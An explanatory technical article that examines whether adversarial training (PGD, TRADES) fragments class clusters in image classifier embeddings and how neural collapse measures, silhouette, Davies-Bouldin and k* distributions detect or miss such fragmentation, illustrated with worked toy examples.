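# Whether adversarial training fragments class clusters, and how cluster fragmentation is measured

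## Class clusters in a network and what adversarial training changes

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Most of its layers turn the picture into a list of numbers, and the last layer turns that list into one score per class. Pictures of the same class tend to produce similar lists, so when the lists are treated as points in space, each class forms a cluster. Adversarial training, a method for making classifiers harder to fool with small deliberate changes to the picture, alters these clusters. Kotyan, Ueda and Vargas (2023), in *k\* Distribution*, reported that adversarially trained models tend to have more "fractured" classes than ordinary ones, a label based on how many of a sample's nearest neighbours share its class (its k\* value). This may mean that the training breaks clusters into pieces, but that needs checking because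 a cluster can also become loose, crowded or mixed while staying whole.

### From a picture to a score

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, give the standard notation. All the layers before the last one compute a function $h(x)$ of the image $x$. The last of these is the penultimate layer, and its output vector is the image's representation, or embedding. The logit layer then computes

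$$W h(x) + b,$$

which has one entry, or logit, per class. The largest entry decides the label. In the small networks that Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 784 pixel values pass through layers of 128 and 64 units and end in 10 scores. The embedding there is a vector of 64 numbers and the logits are a vector of 10.

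Embeddings of the same class group together because of how the network computes class scores from them. The score for class $c$ is the inner product of the embedding with one row of $W$, written $w_c$, plus a constant. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which falls as the correct class takes a larger share of the predicted probability. Moving the embedding of a cat picture along the cat row and away from the other rows lowers this loss, so training pushes all the cat embeddings in the same direction. The loss stays above zero even when the network classifies every training image correctly, so the push continues. If it continues far enough, the result is neural collapse, where the embeddings of each class shrink towards their mean and the class means become equally spaced. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) points out that collapse is a matter of degree, and signs of it appear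 before training error reaches zero.

A network can classify every image correctly even if a class is split into separate clusters. The embeddings that receive the label "cat" fill a convex region with flat sides, so a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. A correctly classified dog therefore cannot lie on the line between two correctly classified cats. But the cats can still occupy two far corners of their region with nothing in between. Kotyan and colleagues likewise warned in 2023 that accuracy can be high whether a class forms several well-separated pieces or one homogeneous cluster.

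The number of pieces in a class cluster can also depend on the layer. In the MNIST network above, $W$ has 10 rows and 64 columns, so at least 54 independent directions in the embedding have no effect on the logits. Two clumps of the digit 7 that differ only along those directions are two pieces in the penultimate layer but one piece in the logit layer. Papers do not all use the same layer. *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses "representation" to mean the penultimate layer, while the 2023 k\* figures for ResNet-50, a common image network, come from the logit layer.

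### Adversarial training, PGD and TRADES

Standard training minimises the loss on unmodified pictures. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst version of each picture that an attacker could produce within a small allowance. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

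$\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $y$ for the correct label, $\delta$ for the change to the picture and $S$ for the set of allowed changes. The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked pictures.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it in small steps:

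$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

If a pixel has the value 120 on a scale from 0 to 255 and the attack may change it by at most 8, the pixel must end between 112 and 128. The attack starts at a random point in that range, say 125. Backpropagation gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel, and PGD keeps only its sign. If the sign is positive, brightening the pixel raises the loss, so a step of size $\alpha = 2$ moves the pixel to 127. Another such step would take it to 129, so the projection $\Pi$ puts it back at 128. PGD updates every pixel in the picture at the same time. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with a bound of 8. They then updated the weights by an ordinary gradient step on the perturbed picture with its original label. Danskin's theorem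 implies that this update lowers the worst-case loss under conditions that do not strictly hold for real networks, but the loss still fell in their experiments.

With pixel values rescaled from 0 to 1, that bound becomes 8/255, about 3% of the range from black to white. Su and colleagues call this bound, with a step of 2/255, the community-wide standard for CIFAR. Bounds for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, are often smaller, and the attack in the 2023 k\* study used 4/255.

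TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, starts from the observation that errors under attack come from two sources: pictures the network gets wrong anyway, and pictures it gets right but which lie so close to a decision boundary that a small change tips them over. Its loss has a term for each:

$$L_{CE}(f(x), y) + \beta \cdot KL\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(\tilde{x})\big).$$

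The cross-entropy term $L_{CE}$ applies to the clean picture. The KL term measures how far the predicted probabilities for the perturbed picture $\tilde{x}$ differ from those for the clean one, and its weight $\beta$ is commonly 6. The TRADES attack maximizes this difference, whether or not the prediction for the clean picture was right. The KL term is zero and has zero gradient at the clean picture, so the attack has to start from a copy with a little random noise. Mądry's min-max method instead trains only on perturbed pictures, and its attack maximizes the loss on the correct label.

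Mądry's method and TRADES both lower accuracy on unmodified pictures. In Zhang and colleagues' 2019 experiments, a wide residual network reached 95.29% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images after standard training and 85.49% after training by Mądry's method. With TRADES on a smaller network, increasing the penalty weight from 0.1 to 5 raised accuracy under attack from about 27% to 51% but lowered clean accuracy from 91% to 82%. *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (2025) still lists this loss of accuracy as a drawback, especially on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. TRADES may also behave differently with many classes, because its KL term sums over all of them. *THAT* (2021), which proposes an alternative, argues that classes with near-zero probability come to dominate the sum.

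Both losses are computed only from the final scores and have no term for the shape of a class, so if adversarial training splits classes up, this is a by-product.

### Four ways a class can be untidy

Spread is how far the samples of a class lie from their class mean. Separation is how far apart the means of different classes lie. Classes overlap when their samples occupy the same region. A class is fragmented when its samples form several pieces, with gaps between the pieces that are large compared with the gaps between samples within a piece.

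Six points per class in two dimensions are enough to distinguish these. In the tidy arrangement, class A is a horizontal row and class B is an identical row 5 units above it. Each of the other arrangements changes one feature of the tidy one.

| Arrangement | Class A | Class B | Average distance of A from its mean | Distance between means | Mixed? | Pieces of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy | row at −5, −3, −1, 1, 3, 5 | same row, 5 units up | 3 | 5 | no | 1 |
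| Large spread | row at −10, −6, −2, 2, 6, 10 | same as tidy | 6 | 5 | no | 1 |
| Poor separation | same as tidy | same row, 3 units up | 3 | 3 | no | 1 |
| Overlap | same as tidy | upright column at 3, heights −1, 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 3 | 5 | yes | 1 |
| Fragmentation | row at −4, −3, −2, 2, 3, 4 | same as tidy | 3 | 5 | no | 2 |

The samples in the stretched row are farther apart but evenly spaced, so no gap splits the row. Lowering row B brings the class means closer, but every sample's nearest neighbour still belongs to its own class. In the overlap arrangement, the column of B crosses the row of A. The A sample at position 3 has B samples one unit above and one unit below it, while the nearest other A sample is two units away. The means are the same distance apart as before, and both classes are still unbroken lines.

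In the last arrangement, class A has split into two groups. Neighbouring points within each group are 1 apart, and the gap between the groups is 4. The average distance from the class mean is unchanged, so it does not reveal the split. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, has fallen from 11.7 to 9.7, so by that measure the class is more compact even though it has split.

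### The question, and why untidy is not an answer

To test whether adversarial training fragments class clusters, researchers can train two copies of a network on the same dataset, one by standard training and the other by adversarial training. They then pass the same unmodified test images of a class through both copies, collect the embeddings from the same layer, and count the separate pieces by the same rule. Adversarial training has fragmented the class if it lies in more pieces in the adversarially trained copy. Because training runs differ by chance, this result is convincing only if it holds over several random starts and across most classes. Results on perturbed images instead show what an attack does to a class after training.

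Much of the evidence that looks relevant to fragmentation shows only that classes are less tidy in general. For example, clean accuracy falls. When a network misclassifies ten more test images in every hundred, some of them probably sit among samples of another class, which is overlap. Whether a few cat images among the dogs also count as a further piece of the cat class depends entirely on the counting rule. Neighbour ranks are ambiguous too. *Linking Robustness and Generalization* (Kotyan, Chen and Vargas, 2024), a follow-up to the 2023 study, describes a low k\* value as a sign of "potential overlap or a fragmented neighborhood", so a shift towards low values cannot by itself distinguish the two. The follow-up also reports that more robust models are less "fractured", but its main table compares only robust models with one another, so that table cannot show how they differ from a standard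 network.

Two-dimensional plots don't settle the question either, because they depend on the projection method. When Kotyan and colleagues projected the logits of one standard ResNet-50 into two dimensions in 2023, t-SNE and UMAP showed tight clusters, but PCA and Isomap showed overlapping ones from the same vectors. Results about the input space are even less direct evidence. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) finds a wider mix of other classes near a test image in pixel space for adversarially trained networks than for standard ones. But a network can map nearby images to distant embeddings, or distant images to nearby ones, so this mix does not determine the shape of the image's class in the penultimate layer.

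Whether adversarial training fragments class clusters matters to people who try to understand a network through its embeddings, partly because accuracy doesn't reveal it. Ismalej and colleagues, who still describe adversarial training as the standard defence, compared 45 adversarially trained networks and found that accuracy under attack and the stability of the embeddings could rank the same defences in opposite orders. They argue that auditors should look at both. Their evidence is modest because the networks are tiny, the attacks take a single step, and the defence with the best accuracy score faced an attack that moved the images only about a quarter as far as another attack did at the same nominal bound. They also measured how far embeddings move under attack, not how many pieces each class cluster splits into.

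A split class can mislead someone interpreting the network. The class mean, often used to summarize how the network represents dogs, can fall in a gap where no dog's embedding lies, as in the last row of the table. Someone who finds two clusters of dogs will also probably look for a difference between the photographs, such as breed or background. But if adversarial training tends to split classes as a side effect, the clusters may result more from the training method than from anything in the photographs.

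## Measuring spread and separation from class means and variances

The simplest way to describe a class of image embeddings is by its mean and variance. Several standard measures of cluster tidiness use little more than these. They measure spread and separation well but are nearly useless for detecting fragmentation, because a class in two pieces can have the same mean and variance as a class in one piece.

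### Class means and covariances

Let $h_{i,c}$ be the embedding of the $i$-th image of class $c$, with $C$ classes of $n$ images each. The class mean $\mu_c$ and the global mean $\mu_G$ are

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} h_{i,c}, \qquad \mu_G = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c} \mu_c.$$

Two matrices describe how the points scatter around these means:

$$\Sigma_W = \frac{1}{Cn}\sum_{c}\sum_{i} (h_{i,c}-\mu_c)(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)^\top, \qquad \Sigma_B = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c} (\mu_c-\mu_G)(\mu_c-\mu_G)^\top.$$

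The within-class covariance $\Sigma_W$ describes the scatter of embeddings around their class mean, averaged over the classes. The between-class covariance $\Sigma_B$ describes the scatter of the class means around the global mean. The diagonal entries of each matrix are the variances of each coordinate. Their sum, the trace, is the average squared distance from the class mean for $\Sigma_W$ and from the global mean for $\Sigma_B$.

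Suppose each embedding is a single number, with class A samples at 0 and 2 and class B samples at 10 and 12. The class means are 1 and 11, and the global mean is 6. Every sample lies 1 from its class mean, so $\Sigma_W = 1$. Each class mean lies 5 from the global mean, so $\Sigma_B = 25$. The variance of all four samples is 26, the sum of $\Sigma_W$ and $\Sigma_B$.

### NC1 and class-distance normalized variance

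$\Sigma_W$ alone is a poor measure of spread, because doubling every embedding quadruples it and leaves the arrangement as it was. Papyan and colleagues therefore compared it with $\Sigma_B$:

$$\mathrm{NC1} = \frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big).$$

In the example, this is $\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{25} = 0.02$. They interpret the trace as an inverse signal-to-noise ratio, with the differences between classes as the signal and the scatter within them as the noise.

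The dagger stands for the pseudo-inverse. $\Sigma_B$ usually has no ordinary inverse, because the $C$ class means differ along at most $C-1$ independent directions. With ten classes and 64-dimensional embeddings, they differ along at most 9 of the 64 directions. The pseudo-inverse inverts $\Sigma_B$ along those 9 and is zero along the other 55, so scatter there adds nothing to NC1.

This can make NC1 badly misleading. If class A consists of the points (0, −5) and (0, 5) and class B of (10, −5) and (10, 5), the class means differ only horizontally and the samples within each class differ only vertically. NC1 is then exactly zero, the value for perfect collapse, even though the two points in each class are as far apart as the class means. Papyan and colleagues' formal definition of variability collapse is stricter because it requires $\Sigma_W$ itself to go to zero, and $\Sigma_W$ is not zero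 in this example.

Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, proposed a measure that compares two classes at a time, the class-distance normalized variance:

$$V(A,B) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)}{2\,\|\mu_A-\mu_B\|^2}.$$

Here $\mathrm{Var}(A)$ is the average squared distance of A's embeddings from their mean. For the four samples on a line, $V = (1+1)/(2\cdot 100) = 0.01$. With more than two classes, researchers average $V$ over all pairs of classes. Computing $V$ does not require a pseudo-inverse, which *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse* (2022) describes as computationally demanding for large models.

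$V$ also counts variance in every direction, so for the square it is 0.25, while NC1 is zero. If the class means are equally spaced, a short calculation shows that NC1 is twice the average $V$, multiplied by the share of within-class variance that lies along directions in which the class means differ. That share is 1 on the line, which gives an NC1 of 0.02, and 0 in the square. Galanti and colleagues found that the two measures behaved in essentially the same way in their networks, but those networks had standard training, and a different training method could change the share.

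Published values of $V$ aren't always comparable, because definitions vary. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti, 2026) leaves out the 2 in the denominator, so its value for the four samples would be 0.02.

### The other neural collapse quantities and nearest class centres

NC1 is one of four quantities that researchers use to track neural collapse. Kothapalli (2022), in *Neural Collapse*, a review, gives formulas for all four. Let $M$ be the matrix whose rows are the centred class means $\mu_c - \mu_G$, each rescaled to length 1, and let $W$ be the weight matrix of the logit layer. Then

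$$\mathrm{NC2} = \left\| \frac{MM^\top}{\|MM^\top\|_F} - E \right\|_F, \qquad \mathrm{NC3} = \left\| \frac{WM^\top}{\|WM^\top\|_F} - E \right\|_F, \qquad E = \frac{1}{\sqrt{C-1}}\Big(I - \frac{1}{C}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top\Big).$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. Up to scale, $E$ holds the inner products between $C$ directions that are equally spaced and as far apart as possible. NC2 is zero when the centred class means point in such directions. The cosine of the angle between any two means is then $-1/(C-1)$, so the angle is 120 degrees for three classes and about 96 degrees for ten. This version rescales every mean to length 1, so it tests only the angles. Papyan and colleagues check separately that the means are equally long. NC3 is zero when the means have this arrangement and each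 row of $W$ points along the mean of its class.

Single embeddings affect NC2 and NC3 only through the class means, so neither carries any information about the shape of a class.

NC4 is the fraction of images for which the network's prediction differs from the class with the nearest mean:

$$\mathrm{NC4} = \frac{1}{Cn}\sum_{c}\sum_{i}\mathbb{I}\Big(\arg\max_{k}\,\big(w_k^\top h_{i,c} + b_k\big) \neq \arg\min_{k}\|h_{i,c}-\mu_k\|\Big),$$

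where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Nearest-class-centre accuracy looks similar but compares the nearest mean with the true label. It is the share of images whose embedding lies closer to the mean of their own class than to any other class mean. Su and colleagues report the two comparisons separately and take the class means from the training images even when they score other images. If an adversarially trained network gets 85% of clean test images right and the nearest-mean rule always agrees with it, NC4 is 0 but the nearest-class-centre accuracy is only 85%. On training images that the network classifies perfectly, the two comparisons give the same result.

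For the four samples on the line, the halfway point between the class means is 6. Every sample lies on the correct side of it, so the accuracy is 100%. The accuracy would still be 100% if class A were at −3 and 5 and class B at 7 and 15, which would leave the means unchanged but make the variance sixteen times as large. Accuracy depends only on which side of the boundary each sample lies, however close it is. *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers* (2022) therefore treats separability by nearest class centres as a weaker form of collapse than a vanishing normalized variance.

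### The silhouette score and the Davies-Bouldin index

Both of these measures come from cluster analysis, where they usually score groups that an algorithm has found. Here the groups are the classes.

The silhouette score starts from two averages for each sample. The first, $a$, is the average distance to the other samples of its own class. The second, $b$, is the average distance to the samples of whichever other class is nearest by that average. The silhouette of the sample is

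$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

It runs from −1 to 1. A value near 1 means the sample is much closer to its own class than to any other, and a negative value means some other class is closer on average.

| Sample | $a$ | $b$ | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at 0 | 2 | (10 + 12) / 2 = 11 | 9/11 ≈ 0.82 |
| A at 2 | 2 | (8 + 10) / 2 = 9 | 7/9 ≈ 0.78 |
| B at 10 | 2 | (10 + 8) / 2 = 9 | 7/9 ≈ 0.78 |
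| B at 12 | 2 | (12 + 10) / 2 = 11 | 9/11 ≈ 0.82 |

The average over the four samples is 0.80. The outer samples score slightly higher because they are farther from the other class.

The Davies-Bouldin index works with whole classes. If $S_c$ is the average distance of the samples of class $c$ from their mean, the index is

$$DB = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}\max_{k\neq c}\frac{S_c+S_k}{\|\mu_c-\mu_k\|}.$$

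A lower index is better. In the example, $S$ is 1 for both classes and the means are 10 apart, so the index is 0.2. Each class contributes only its worst pairing, so the index is close to zero only if every class is compact and far from the nearest other class. Some versions replace the average distance with the root-mean-square distance, so the index depends only on the class means and variances.

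### Two classes with the same mean and variance

Consider two possible versions of class A, each with four samples:

$$\{0,\,0,\,2,\,2\} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \{1-\sqrt{2},\;1,\;1,\;1+\sqrt{2}\}.$$

Both classes have mean 1 and variance 1. In the first, every sample is 1 away from the mean. In the second, the squared distances from the mean are 2, 0, 0 and 2, which average to 1. But the first class forms two separate groups, with no samples at its mean, while the second has half its samples exactly at the mean. The second class also has gaps because it has only four samples, but a large bell-shaped class can have the same mean and variance with no gap.

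Let class B consist of two samples at 10 and two at 12. The measures then come out as follows.

| Measure | A as two islands | A with a central mass |
|---|---|---|
| NC1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Normalized variance $V$ | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Nearest-class-centre accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Silhouette, averaged over class A | 0.865 | 0.857 |
| Davies-Bouldin index | 0.20 | 0.17 |

The first two rows have to agree because NC1 and $V$ are computed only from means and variances. Adding dimensions doesn't help, because any class made of two round clumps has the same mean and covariance matrix as some single elongated bell-shaped cloud.

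The silhouette score and the Davies-Bouldin index use distances between samples or from the mean, so they can differ between the broken and unbroken versions of a class, but neither detects the split reliably. The silhouette score is slightly better for the broken class, because its samples are 1.33 apart on average, against 1.41 in the unbroken class. The Davies-Bouldin index is better for the unbroken class. However, the tidy row and the split row in the earlier table of arrangements have the same average distance from their mean, 3, so the index is 1.2 for both. $V$ improves when that row splits, from 0.47 to 0.43.

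If adversarial training raises NC1 or $V$, the classes have become more spread out relative to the distance between them, but the number of pieces within each class may have increased, decreased or stayed the same. Finding those pieces requires methods that detect gaps inside a class.

### When a small variance limits the pieces

There is one case where the variance does constrain fragmentation. Suppose a class splits into two pieces that hold shares $q$ and $1-q$ of its samples, and the means of the pieces are a distance $g$ apart. The split alone contributes $q(1-q)g^2$ to the variance of the class. If both classes in a pair have the same variance and their means are a distance $D$ apart, it follows that

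$$\frac{g}{D} \le \sqrt{\frac{V}{q(1-q)}}.$$

With $V = 0.01$, two equal pieces can be at most 0.2 times as far apart as the class means. The islands at 0 and 2 are exactly at this limit. With $V = 0.0001$, the limit is 0.02. So when spread is tiny compared with separation, any large pieces must be close together relative to the distance between the class means.

The limit is much weaker for small pieces. At $V = 0.01$, a piece with 5% of the samples can lie almost halfway to the next class mean, and a piece with 1% can lie all the way there. The argument also depends on the total variance, which $V$ includes. A small NC1 limits only the part of the gap along directions in which the class means differ, as the square shows.

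A class can be split into subclusters even when those subclusters lie close together. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five, pairing airplanes with dogs, for example, and trained a ResNet-18 on the merged labels using standard training. NC1 fell towards zero, as neural collapse predicts. But within each merged class they found two subclusters that matched the original classes, and these remained after 1,000 passes through the training data.

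They then tested whether the subclusters were more than an artefact of a plot. They projected each merged class into two dimensions with t-SNE, split it into two clusters with k-means, and trained a linear classifier on the embeddings with the resulting ten labels. The classifier reached over 93% accuracy on the original ten-class test set, about as good as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. This suggests the subclusters were real, because the network had never received the original labels and an arbitrary split of each merged class would not have recovered them. The number of clusters is not itself a finding, since k-means returns as many as the user requests. Average squared distances in the full embedding space, without any projection, were also smaller within an original class than between the two halves of a merged one.

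Yang and colleagues deliberately put unrelated things under one label, so ordinary classes may contain less structure of this kind. Still, in their networks a class can be almost fully collapsed, as measured by NC1, and also fragmented, if fragmentation means that the gaps between pieces are large compared with the gaps inside a piece. If the gaps between pieces are instead compared with the distance between class means, each merged class counts as one piece.

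### Rescaling, dimension and elongated classes

Multiplying every embedding by the same number changes none of these measures, since each is a ratio or depends only on which distance is smaller. Stretching a single direction can change them, even if the network's scores stay the same. For example, a network can triple one coordinate of its embeddings and divide the matching column of $W$ by three without changing its scores for any image. The table shows how such a stretch affects the square, and how extra dimensions affect the example with samples at 0, 2, 10 and 12. For the last two rows, the classes are large, with half of their samples at each position, and the noise has variance 1 in each of 100 added dimensions.

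| Arrangement | NC1 | $V$ | Nearest-centre accuracy | Silhouette | Davies-Bouldin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0 | 0.25 | 100% | 0.17 | 1.0 |
| Square, stretched vertically by 3 | 0 | 2.25 | 100% | −0.31 | 3.0 |
| Samples on a line | 0.02 | 0.01 | 100% | 0.90 | 0.2 |
| The same with 100 noisy dimensions | 0.02 | 1.01 | 100% | 0.18 | 2.0 |

After the stretch, every sample is closer on average to the other class than to its own, so the silhouette score is negative, but a vertical line still separates the classes perfectly. NC1 and nearest-centre accuracy stay the same because the stretch is perpendicular to the line between the class means. A slanted stretch could change them too.

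The noisy dimensions have a similar effect. They add 100 to the variance of each class but nothing to the distance between the class means, so $V$ rises about a hundredfold. Distances within and between classes become more similar, which lowers the silhouette score towards zero. A wider network can therefore have a much worse $V$, silhouette score or Davies-Bouldin index even if it separates the classes equally well.

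The error of the nearest-mean rule shows most clearly how much the shape of a class matters. Galanti and colleagues proved that for $k$ classes this error is at most $16(k-1)\,V\,(1+1/n)$, where $V$ is the average over pairs and $n$ is the number of samples used to estimate each mean. For two classes with $V = 0.01$ and many samples, the bound is 16%. If the classes are round, the 1 in $(1+1/n)$ becomes $1/p$, where $p$ is the embedding dimension, because a round class spreads its variance equally over all $p$ directions and only the variance along the line between two means affects whether a sample falls on the wrong side. An elongated class may have all or none of its variance along that line, and $V$ is the same in both cases.

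To deal with elongated classes, *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) introduced a directional version, which keeps only the variance along the line between the means. In Luthra and colleagues' notation it is

$$\tilde{V}_{AB} = \frac{u^\top \Sigma_A\, u}{\|\mu_A-\mu_B\|^2},$$

where $\Sigma_A$ is the covariance matrix of class A alone and $u$ is the unit vector that points from one mean to the other. They show that, when the means are known exactly, the chance of mistaking a sample of A for one of B is at most about four times this value, and that no bound based only on variances can improve on the factor of four.

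Luthra and colleagues also found that in networks trained without labels, the directional variance falls sharply during training while the total within-class variance stays large. Real embeddings can therefore resemble the square, with most of the scatter in directions that don't affect the choice between classes. The directional version better predicts classification errors for such networks, but it is even less useful for finding fragments, since a class can split along any of those directions without changing its value.

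## Measuring neighbourhood purity with the k* distribution

Class means and variances do not show which samples lie next to each other. In December 2023, Kotyan and colleagues proposed a measure based only on this information. A sample's k\* value is found by ranking its neighbours from nearest to farthest, taking the rank of the first one with a different label, and dividing it by the size of the sample's class. The values of all samples in a class form its k\* distribution.

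The k* distribution changes when samples of other classes lie between the pieces of a class, so it can reflect fragmentation. But the labels "fractured", "overlapped" and "clustered" depend only on its skewness, which is weakly related to the number of pieces.

### From ranked neighbours to k\* values

The method needs a trained network, a layer and a set of labelled images. For each image there are four steps:

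1. Compute the distance from the image's vector to the vectors of all other images, whatever their class.
2. Sort the other images from nearest to farthest.
3. Find the first one with a different label and note its rank.
4. Divide the rank by the number of images in the class.

If sample $p$ belongs to a class of $n$ samples and $y_{(i)}$ is the label of its $i$-th nearest neighbour, then

$$k^*_p = \frac{1}{n}\,\min\{\,i : y_{(i)} \neq y_p\,\}.$$

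The value ranges from $1/n$, when the nearest neighbour has a different label, to 1, when all $n-1$ other members of the class are nearer than any sample from another class.

Suppose class A has samples at 0, 1, 2 and 7 on a line, and class B has one sample at 5.

| Sample of A | Neighbours in order, up to the first from B | Rank | k\* value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A at 1, A at 2, B at 5 | 3 | 0.75 |
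| 1 | A at 0 and A at 2 (tied), B at 5 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 2 | A at 1, A at 0, B at 5 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 7 | B at 5 | 1 | 0.25 |

Kotyan and colleagues summarize the values of a class by their mean $\mu$, their standard deviation $\sigma$ and their skewness,

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p}\Big(\frac{k^*_p-\mu}{\sigma}\Big)^3.$$

In the example, the mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.217. Three samples lie 0.125 above the mean and one lies 0.375 below it. Cubing the deviations gives the largest one the most weight, so the skewness is negative (−1.15). Skewness is negative when most samples have fairly high values and a few have much lower ones, and positive in the opposite case.

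### The three labels

A class is "fractured" if the skewness of its k\* distribution is above 0.5. Kotyan and colleagues use the term for a class split into several clusters with other classes in between, so that most samples belong to a small cluster and have a low k\* value. A class is "overlapped" if the skewness is between −0.5 and 0.5. Some of its samples lie in a region shared with another class, others lie deep inside their own, and the k\* values are spread almost evenly. A class is "clustered" if the skewness is below −0.5. Most of its samples lie well inside one homogeneous cluster, and only those at the edge have low k\* values.

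The cut-offs come from observation. According to a footnote, the interval from −0.5 to 0.5 best represented overlapped classes, but the footnote gives no derivation or test on data where the answer was known. Zero is a sensible centre because evenly spread values have no skewness, but the width of the interval is a judgement. Chance also matters at this scale, since the skewness of fifty independent draws from a uniform distribution has a standard error of about 0.2. The k\* values are also not independent, because nearby samples often share the same first foreign neighbour.

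In the August 2024 revision of their paper, Kotyan and colleagues applied the labels to several standard image networks. In ResNet-50, airplanes had a skewness of −0.84 ("clustered"), cars −0.17 ("overlapped") and bicycles 2.60 ("fractured"). The label for bicycles depended on the network. Bicycles were "fractured" in ResNeXt-101, a relative of ResNet-50, "overlapped" in a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches, and "clustered" in EfficientNet-B0. The ViT and EfficientNet-B0 results for bicycles differed little, with mean k\* values of 0.41 and 0.44 and skewness of −0.20 and −0.53. Accuracy on bicycles was at least 96% in all four networks.

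### Toy classes with a known number of pieces

The labels are meant to describe arrangements, so they can be tested on arrangements where the number of pieces is known. If a class of 80 samples forms two islands, one of 60 and one of 20, with samples of other classes between them, each sample's nearest neighbours are the other members of its island, followed by a foreign sample. In the island of 60, that foreign sample has rank 60, so the k\* value is 60/80 = 0.75. In the island of 20, the k\* value is 0.25. These values occur in the same proportions as in the four-sample example, so the skewness is also the same.

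| Arrangement of the 80 samples | Pieces | Mean k\* | Standard deviation | Skewness | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One isolated cluster | 1 | 1 | 0 | undefined | none |
| Islands of 60 and 20 | 2 | 0.625 | 0.217 | −1.15 | "clustered" |
| Islands of 40, 20, 10 and 10 | 4 | 0.344 | 0.162 | −0.21 | "overlapped" |
| Eight islands of 10 | 8 | 0.125 | 0 | undefined | none |
| Ten islands of 6 and ten of 2 | 20 | 0.063 | 0.022 | −1.15 | "clustered" |
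| One island of 20 and twelve of 5 | 13 | 0.109 | 0.081 | 1.15 | "fractured" |
| One blob, mixed evenly with another class | 1 | 0.025 | 0.018 | about 2.1 | "fractured" |

Only one of the five broken classes is labelled "fractured". The class in twenty pieces has the same skewness as the class in two, because its k\* values are exactly a tenth as large and scaling every value by the same factor doesn't change skewness. In the class split into eight equal islands, every sample has the same k\* value, so the standard deviation is zero and the skewness is undefined (zero divided by zero). It is also undefined for the ideal class, a single cluster far from everything else.

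A class in two clean islands can never be "fractured". If the larger island holds a share $q$ of the samples, then

$$\gamma = -\frac{2q-1}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}},$$

which is never positive. The class is "clustered" if the larger island holds more than about 62% of the samples, "overlapped" if it holds less, and has no defined skewness if the islands are equal. More generally, clean islands count as "fractured" only if most of the samples are in small islands and a minority are in much larger ones.

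The evenly mixed blob is mislabelled in the opposite way. The class is in one piece and completely overlaps another, but it is labelled "fractured". About half its samples have a foreign nearest neighbour, a quarter have their first foreign neighbour at rank 2, an eighth at rank 3, and so on. Most values are therefore at or near the minimum, with a thin tail above them, so the skewness is strongly positive. The label "overlapped" fits a class that is mixed in one part and pure in another.

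Skewness reflects how unevenly purity is distributed among the samples of a class. The mean is more informative about islands. For clean islands, the mean equals the sum of the squares of each island's share of the class, so its inverse can be read as an effective number of islands. This number is 1.6 for islands of 60 and 20, 2.9 for the class in four pieces, and 8 for the eight equal islands. But it would be 40 for the evenly mixed blob, so the mean cannot distinguish splitting from mixing.

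A single foreign sample, such as a mislabelled photograph, can also lower the mean k\* value sharply, because the search stops at the first foreign neighbour. If 80 samples lie in an evenly spaced row with one foreign sample exactly in the middle, the mean drops from 1 to 0.375, almost as low as for the class in four islands, and the skewness is −0.93.

The islands in the table lower the k\* values only because other classes lie between them. If the gap between islands of 60 and 20 samples is empty, and all other classes are farther away than the islands are from each other, each sample's 79 nearest neighbours belong to its own class. All the k\* values are then 1, as for an unbroken class. Kotyan and colleagues acknowledge that ranking neighbours discards absolute distances, which is a serious loss when measuring fragmentation because the islands are separated by distance.

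A plot of the whole k\* distribution shows more detail than its skewness. Islands of 60 and 20 samples would appear as two spikes, at 0.75 and 0.25. Kotyan and colleagues also plot every sample's full ranked list of neighbours, coloured by whether they share its label. For a sample from the smaller island, the list starts with an unbroken run of its own class, followed by other classes and then its own class again. For a sample in a mixed blob, neighbours from its own class and other classes alternate from the start.

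### "Fractured" classes in real networks

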